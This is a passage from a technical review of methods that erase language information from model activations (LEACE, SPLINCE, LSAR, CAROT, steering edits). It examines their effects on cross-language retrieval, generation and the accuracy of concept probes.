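Pδ_language = 0 and Pδ_concept = δ_concept

where δ_language is the difference between the language means and δ_concept the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Like LEACE, the method deletes the difference between languages. The extra condition keeps the covariance between the activations and the concept label exactly as it was. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE chooses the one that changes the activations least.

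The condition preserves both the direction and the length of the concept difference. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the size of the covariance would be a weaker requirement. A map could then rotate the concept into a new direction, where a frozen probe would not detect it.

Applied to the example with a cosine of 0.6, let the concept direction be (1, 0) and the language direction (0.6, 0.8). The matrix that meets both conditions turns an activation (x₁, x₂) into

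(x₁ − 0.75x₂, 0)

After the SPLINCE edit, a frozen probe that reads the first coordinate gives the same class averages as before, +1 and −1. Ordinary projection would have shrunk them to +0.64 and −0.64. But SPLINCE also adds the noise in x₂ to the score, which raises the score's standard deviation from 1 to 1.25. Accuracy is therefore Φ(1/1.25) = Φ(0.8), or 79%, the same as with ordinary projection.

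So preserving the covariance does not necessarily preserve accuracy. SPLINCE stretches what remains of the concept to make up for the deleted part, and this also amplifies the noise. The method can still help a frozen probe in higher dimensions, or a probe whose training penalises large weights, because a stronger concept signal needs smaller weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that retraining the linear probe without such a penalty removes the advantage over LEACE, because both methods delete the same directions and so leave the same information.

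One SPLINCE test removes language from the embeddings of a toxicity detector, with up to 90% of the English texts toxic. This is the unequal-proportions problem again, and SPLINCE can't fully solve it. Once the language means are equal, every linear score has the same average in each language, even if one language's sample is more toxic. And if the concept direction lies wholly inside the language subspace, no matrix can meet both of SPLINCE's conditions, because it would have to delete and keep the same direction.

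### Concepts that belong to a language

Grammatical gender is a clear example of a concept that Spanish and English don't share. Spanish assigns every noun a gender, so "mesa" (table) is feminine and "libro" (book) is masculine. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so an English probe for it would have nothing to learn from, and there is no English concept direction for a correction to preserve.

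The more likely problem is interference with a related concept, such as whether a text is about a woman. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) found that, in languages with grammatical gender, the word vectors of nouns for objects lie closer to those of other nouns of the same gender. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that these associations are stronger than those between gender and subject matter, which researchers usually study. A probe trained on English could therefore mistake a Spanish text full of feminine nouns for one about women.

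Centering can't remove the grammatical gender signal, because it leaves the difference between masculine and feminine nouns intact. LSAR may also miss the signal if the two genders roughly cancel in the Spanish mean. A method based on translation differences, such as DIFFPCA, is more likely to find it. Translating "table" as "mesa" adds a feminine signal and translating "book" as "libro" adds a masculine one, so the differences vary along a gender direction even though they cancel on average. But Spanish also uses feminine forms for most words that refer to women, so deleting that direction could remove part of the concept the probe needs.

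Labelled words can be used to separate grammatical gender from social gender. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) used about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns to find a grammatical direction, which predicted the gender of nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. The paper then removed this direction from the overall gender direction and used the remainder to measure social gender. The remainder loses whatever the two kinds of gender had in common. Gonen and colleagues instead neutralised gender in the surrounding words before training the vectors, which also improved matching between languages. Their method required a tool for analysing word forms in each language, so it takes much more work than subtracting a mean.

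Politeness is a different problem because languages differ in how often they express it. Japanese speakers choose between plain and polite verb endings, and German speakers between "du" and "Sie", while English has only "you". If most of a Japanese sample uses polite endings, the Japanese mean includes that politeness, and centering makes an ordinarily polite Japanese message score as neutral. This is the right result if the probe should detect messages that are unusually polite for their language, but not if it should detect polite wording as such. Unlabelled text can't settle which meaning of "polite" to use. Translated samples don't avoid the choice either, since anyone translating "you" into German has to pick a form.

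**Judgements that depend on culture** can differ even when the text and its translation match perfectly. A joke about a monarch may be harmless to readers in one country and offensive, or illegal, in another. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the target error:

target error ≤ source error + difference between the activations + disagreement between the labels

Centering and related methods can reduce only the difference between the languages' activations. If Thai annotators would label 10% of the texts differently from American ones, a probe that reproduces the American labels perfectly is wrong about 10% of the texts by the Thai annotators' standards, however well the activations align.

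Alignment can even make such a probe worse. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, source activations are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those in the upper half are positive. Target activations lie between 1 and 2, and those in the lower half are positive. A source-trained probe with a threshold at −0.5 classifies every target text as positive and is right half the time. Mean shifting subtracts 2 from the target activations, so the two sets of activations coincide and the probe misclassifies every target text.

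A test set made by translating English texts and copying their labels would not reveal a cultural disagreement. Its Thai texts would have American labels, so a probe could score perfectly and still misjudge what Thai readers find offensive. Detecting the problem requires labels from people who speak the language and know the culture.

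## Measured effects on meaning and model behaviour

In published tests, removing language-specific information from finished text embeddings rarely damages their meaning, and it can make texts in different languages much easier to match. Editing activations while a model generates text is riskier. In one study, the edit that most improved a model's maths accuracy also caused it to give about a fifth of its answers in the wrong language. Few studies measure a probe's accuracy within one language before and after the removal, although this is the most important measurement for a probe.

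### Concept probes within one language

Projecting out language directions can delete part of a concept. A team could check for this by training a Hindi harmfulness probe, removing the directions, then retraining the probe and testing it on Hindi again. A drop in accuracy would mean that the removal had deleted part of the concept. Centering can't cause such a drop in an ordinary linear probe.

Krahn and Fosler-Lussier came close to this test with the speech probes they trained and tested on a single language. Centering could have changed these probes' accuracy because they aren't ordinary linear probes. On the Bible recordings, the probes kept their advantage after centering, so the subtraction can't have removed much of the information they used. But part of that advantage came from the speakers' voices, and the probes match whole sentences instead of detecting one concept.

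The closest result for projection comes from Xie and colleagues, who trained a sentiment classifier only on English. Its accuracy on English reviews was about the same after LSAR as before. None of the studies discussed here reports the same comparison for a truth or harmfulness probe in a large language model.

*Cross-neutralising* (2020) reports that subtracting each language's own mean lowered probe accuracy to chance in every language. The probes predicted a grammatical property of a whole language, such as how it forms yes/no questions. Such a property is the same for every sentence in a language, so it is part of the language mean. Once all languages have the same mean, the group with a question particle and the group without one also have the same mean, and a retrained linear probe has nothing to learn from. Truth and harmfulness vary from text to text, so this result doesn't suggest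 that centering would remove them.

### Matching texts across languages

Other tests check meaning indirectly, by measuring how well a text's vector retrieves its translation. *The Medium Is Not the Message* applied LEACE to text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text for search. One test used summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. For each pair of languages, the researchers pooled about 3,800 summaries and searched the pool for each summary's counterpart in the other language. The table shows how often the top result was correct for three of the ten models, before and after LEACE.

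| Model | German–Italian | German–French | French–Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large | 17.5% → 82.6% | 30.0% → 85.2% | 83.1% → 98.3% |
| Nomic-v2 | 60.0% → 76.5% | 59.6% → 76.7% | 96.8% → 97.9% |
| MiniLM | 0.3% → 2.3% | 0.8% → 3.0% | 4.0% → 26.0% |

The starting scores are low because the pool mixes two languages. German summaries are close to each other just because they are all in German, so unrelated German cases can rank above the Italian version of the right one. With two languages, LEACE deletes a single direction. That was enough for E5-large to find most of the correct matches, so its embeddings must already have contained the meaning. MiniLM, which was built for English, still did badly because LEACE can't add meaning that the model never encoded.

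The gains might be smaller on new text, because the researchers fitted LEACE on the same summaries they then searched, which guarantees that every language has the same mean. They also matched English news articles with articles about similar events in Spanish, German and Chinese. All ten models improved on this task, but by less, with E5-large going from 43.6% to 59.2%.

LEACE made much less difference on 28 translation-matching tasks, where the model E5-large-instruct had to find a sentence's counterpart in another language. The F1 score (maximum 1) changed by less than 0.01 in over half of the tasks and never fell by more than 0.01. (The published table accounts for only 27 tasks, with 12 larger gains and 15 changes below 0.01.) The largest gain was from 0.283 to 0.500, on a Persian chatbot dataset. Scores also rose on two collections that cover lower-resource languages, from 0.853 to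 0.892 on NusaX (Indonesia) and from 0.807 to 0.839 on NollySenti (Nigeria).

The gains are probably smaller partly because the candidates in these tasks are all in the target language. A shift shared by all of them adds nearly the same amount to every candidate's score, so it hardly changes their order, just as mean shifting leaves AUROC within a language unchanged. Some of the scores were also already high.

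The researchers separately tested whether an eraser fitted on one dataset damages embeddings of other texts. On five legal search tasks, no score fell by more than 0.009 out of 1. These erasers removed information about a document's source, such as whether it was a newspaper article or a summary of a bill in Congress, not its language. Each deleted only one direction, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of deleting ten or more language directions. Even deleting one direction badly damaged performance on unrelated tasks when it was the direction with the most variance.

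*The Medium Is Not the Message* also cites earlier work in which LEACE had mixed results for multilingual search. It suggests that matching a short query to a long document may benefit less than matching two documents of the same kind.

### Why low-resource captions stay hard to match

Han and colleagues tested whether removing language-specific information would improve image search in low-resource languages. They used two encoders, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, which place images and captions in the same space, where an image should lie closest to its own caption. The high-resource languages were English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, and the low-resource ones were Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. The table shows how often each encoder found the right caption for an image in a test with 1,000 images.

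| Edit to the caption vectors | MetaCLIP-2, high-resource | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource | SigLIP-2, high-resource | SigLIP-2, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 44.1% | 63.3% | 21.7% |
| LEACE | 77.5% | 43.0% | 64.0% | 21.6% |
| 12 random directions deleted | 78.2% | 43.6% | 63.0% | 21.8% |
| INLP, 128 directions | 77.3% | 43.8% | 62.0% | 21.2% |
| 128 random directions deleted | 76.5% | 40.9% | 61.2% | 20.4% |

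LEACE reduced a linear language classifier's accuracy from over 99% to about chance but changed these averages by at most 1.1 points, about as much as deleting 12 random directions did. Low-resource retrieval stayed within 1.5 points of its original level even after INLP deleted 128 directions. Deleting 128 random directions hurt retrieval slightly more, so the language directions seem to contain no more of a caption's meaning than other directions do.

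The captions therefore kept their meaning, but retrieval did not improve for low-resource languages. This is expected if an image's candidate captions are all in one language, because shifting them all by the same amount hardly changes their order. Poor retrieval in low-resource languages must have a cause other than a linear language signal in the final vectors.

To find where the problem arises, Han and colleagues ran Swahili captions through MetaCLIP-2's text encoder and, three layers before the end, replaced the activation at the end-of-text position with the one from the English caption of the same image. The encoder uses this position to summarise the caption. Accuracy for Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost the same as for English captions (69.4%). Average accuracy over the five low-resource languages rose from 44.1% to 73.4%. Using the activation from an unrelated English caption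 instead lowered the average to 7.7%.

The last three layers therefore work well when they receive a good activation, and the problem with Swahili starts earlier. The swap doesn't show that the Swahili activation contained the missing meaning, because the English caption supplied it. In a second experiment, which used no English caption at test time, Han and colleagues raised Swahili accuracy to 42.1% by retraining only the first four layers of MetaCLIP-2 on translated captions. Deleting language directions from the encoder's output, by contrast, did not help.

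The low-resource vectors aren't empty, either. When Han and colleagues averaged the vectors of the five low-resource captions for each image, MetaCLIP-2's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 77.8%. This suggests that each vector contains part of the meaning along with errors that differ between languages and partly cancel out. (The captions aren't exact translations of one another, so the average may also contain more detail about the image.)

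Subtracting a mean removes only a constant shift, so it can't correct errors that vary from caption to caption. A harmfulness probe might fail in Swahili for the same reason. Its AUROC would then be low, and improving it would take a better model or a probe trained on Swahili. This is an extrapolation, since Han and colleagues studied caption encoders, not probes on language models.

### What LEACE takes out of a language model

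Yamamoto and colleagues looked directly at what LEACE removes, as part of a method called CAROT that aligns a prompt's activations with those of its English translation. CAROT has three steps:

1. LEACE splits each token's activation h into a language-neutral part, which is the output of LEACE, and a language part, which is h minus that output.
2. An algorithm matches the prompt's tokens with those of the English translation and moves their language-neutral parts towards the English ones. Tokens without a clear match stay as they are.
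3. CAROT adds the original language part back.

The split worked largely as intended in Llama-3.1-8B. In the language part, sentences in the same language had cosine similarities close to 1, regardless of meaning. In the language-neutral part, a sentence was more similar to its translation than to other sentences in its own language. So LEACE mostly removed a component that was nearly the same for every sentence in a language, as the additive hypothesis predicts.

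A cosine close to 1 doesn't rule out a small loss of meaning. If every language part also contained a random piece of meaning a tenth as long as the constant part and at right angles to it, the cosine between two sentences' language parts would still be about 0.99. A concept probe could depend on that piece. Measuring the probe's accuracy before and after the split would show whether it does, but Yamamoto and colleagues did not train concept probes.

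The split was less complete for six languages that were not in LEACE's fitting data, including German, Turkish and Swahili. In Yamamoto and colleagues' plots, the language-neutral parts of sentences in these languages still formed loose clusters by language. The removed parts also clearly separated the six languages, so the fitted directions captured some, but not all, of what distinguishes them. A probe for Swahili should therefore use an eraser whose fitting data includes Swahili.

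CAROT restores the language part because the model needs it to answer in the right language. Yamamoto and colleagues compared CAROT with adding the average English-minus-target difference to the activations, which amounts to mean shifting inside a running model. On a reading test, this lowered the share of Qwen3-4B's answers in the language of the question from 90.1% to 75.8%. With CAROT the share was 89.5%. (The settings that did best on validation data used twice the average difference for Qwen3-4B, so the comparison is with a strong shift.)

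The evidence that the split itself protects the output language is weaker. Yamamoto and colleagues also ran CAROT without LEACE, so that it aligned whole activations. Across three models and four tests, including LEACE raised accuracy in 9 of 12 cases but produced more answers in the right language in only 5. Answers in the right language became more common in all four Llama tests and slightly less common in all four Qwen3 tests.

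CAROT can improve accuracy substantially, raising Qwen3-4B's score on a test of factual knowledge from 56.8% to 68.0%. But it feeds the model information from an English translation of each question, so these gains don't show what removing language-specific information would achieve without a translation.

### Edits made while a model generates text

Earlier experiments on encoder models showed that language information affects a model's output. *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (2023) used INLP to find directions that distinguish two languages in mBERT and XLM-R, then pushed activations towards one of the two. Words in that language became more likely and words in the other less likely, while words in the remaining languages were unaffected. Deleting the directions also made both models worse at predicting missing words, and the effect was much larger in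 XLM-R than in mBERT after the same number of INLP rounds.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, proposed that language information gets in the way of reasoning. They estimated a language subspace at each layer from 7,500 translated maths problems, using the LSAR procedure, and edited the activations of the prompt:

h′ = h − λUUᵀh

In the middle layers, λ is between 0 and 0.4, which shrinks the language component. In the upper layers, λ is between −0.4 and 0, which enlarges the component again so that the model still answers in the right language.

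On the MGSM maths problems, average accuracy over eleven languages rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 69.8% to 70.8%, and the share of answers in the right language rose from 79.8% to 84.4%. Gains were often larger on other tests. On XWinograd, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, the same model improved from 68.1% to 74.0%.

The effects depend heavily on the strength of the edit. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, strong removal raised accuracy in Thai by more than 10 points, but the share of output in Thai fell from about 90% to below 40%. The shares for Bengali and Swahili also fell steeply, while those for English and Chinese hardly changed. Editing the upper layers caused a sharp drop too, which fits with their role in preparing the words of the answer.

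Zhao and colleagues searched over strengths to find the best results. With 250 problems per language, a one-point gain is only two or three problems, so choosing strengths on the test problems could produce part of a small gain by luck. Yamamoto and colleagues reran the method on three models, including Qwen3-4B from the original ten, and chose one pair of strengths per model using separate validation questions. Accuracy rose in 8 of 12 combinations of model and test, but it fell in all three models on GMMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's GMMLU accuracy dropped from 48.4% to 43.7%.

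Punglia and colleagues tested whether such edits produce more answers that are both correct and in the language of the problem. They tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B, varying how they found the subspace, how many directions it had, how they removed it and how strongly. Each version used the same settings for all eleven languages. The table compares the unedited model with the versions that did best on accuracy and on the combined measure of accuracy and language.

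| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half the reference dose | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, full reference dose | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The most accurate edit raised accuracy by 3 points but lowered the share of answers that met both conditions by almost 9 points. Of the 37 versions, 12 raised accuracy and only three raised that share. Even the best of those three needs confirming on new problems, because Punglia and colleagues chose it using the same problems on which they report its results. They also caution that their set-up differs from Zhao and colleagues', so the loss of language here doesn't overturn the earlier gains.

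To test whether switching language could explain the higher accuracy, Punglia and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the activations. They kept each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English. Over nine languages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 1.8 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 64.7 points. With Chinese examples, accuracy rose by 3.4 points and the share fell by 95.5 points. Getting the model to work in English or Chinese can therefore be enough to raise accuracy by about as much as activation edits do.

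The length limit may also have favoured switching to English, because a model that switches could get more problems right just by finishing its answers. In the editing experiments, Punglia and colleagues cut answers off at 512 tokens, and the unedited model reached that limit in 78.8% of its Telugu answers and 36.8% of its Bengali ones. English usually needs far fewer tokens. In Yamamoto and colleagues' sample for Llama-3.1-8B, questions that averaged 83 tokens in English averaged 601 in Telugu.

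It is less certain that a prompt can keep the accuracy gain without the switch to English. When Punglia and colleagues used English examples but told the model GLM-Z1 to answer in the problem's language, 72.5% of answers were both correct and in that language, compared with 70.4% with the original prompt. In a second run, the figures were 72.0% and 73.8%. Over the two runs, the instruction reversed the drop caused by the English examples but barely improved on the original prompt.

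### Why correcting a probe doesn't change the model's answers

A probe correction doesn't carry this risk if it works on a copy. The monitoring software copies the activation at one layer, subtracts the language mean or deletes the language directions from the copy, and computes a score. The original activation goes on to the next layer unchanged, so the model writes the same answer, in the same language, as it would have without the probe.

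A bad correction can cause missed detections and false alarms, and a projection can remove part of the concept. If the software blocks every answer the probe flags, users will notice the false alarms. But the correction can't make the model reason worse or switch to English, so a team can try several corrections on stored activations and compare them on labelled examples before using any.

Better answers from an edited model are weak evidence that a similar edit would help a probe. The improvement may come from a change of language or from how later layers respond to the edit, and neither affects a probe that reads a copy of the activations. If a team edits the model as it runs, a probe at a later layer receives activations unlike those it was trained on, so the team needs to recompute the language means from the edited model and recheck the probe's threshold.
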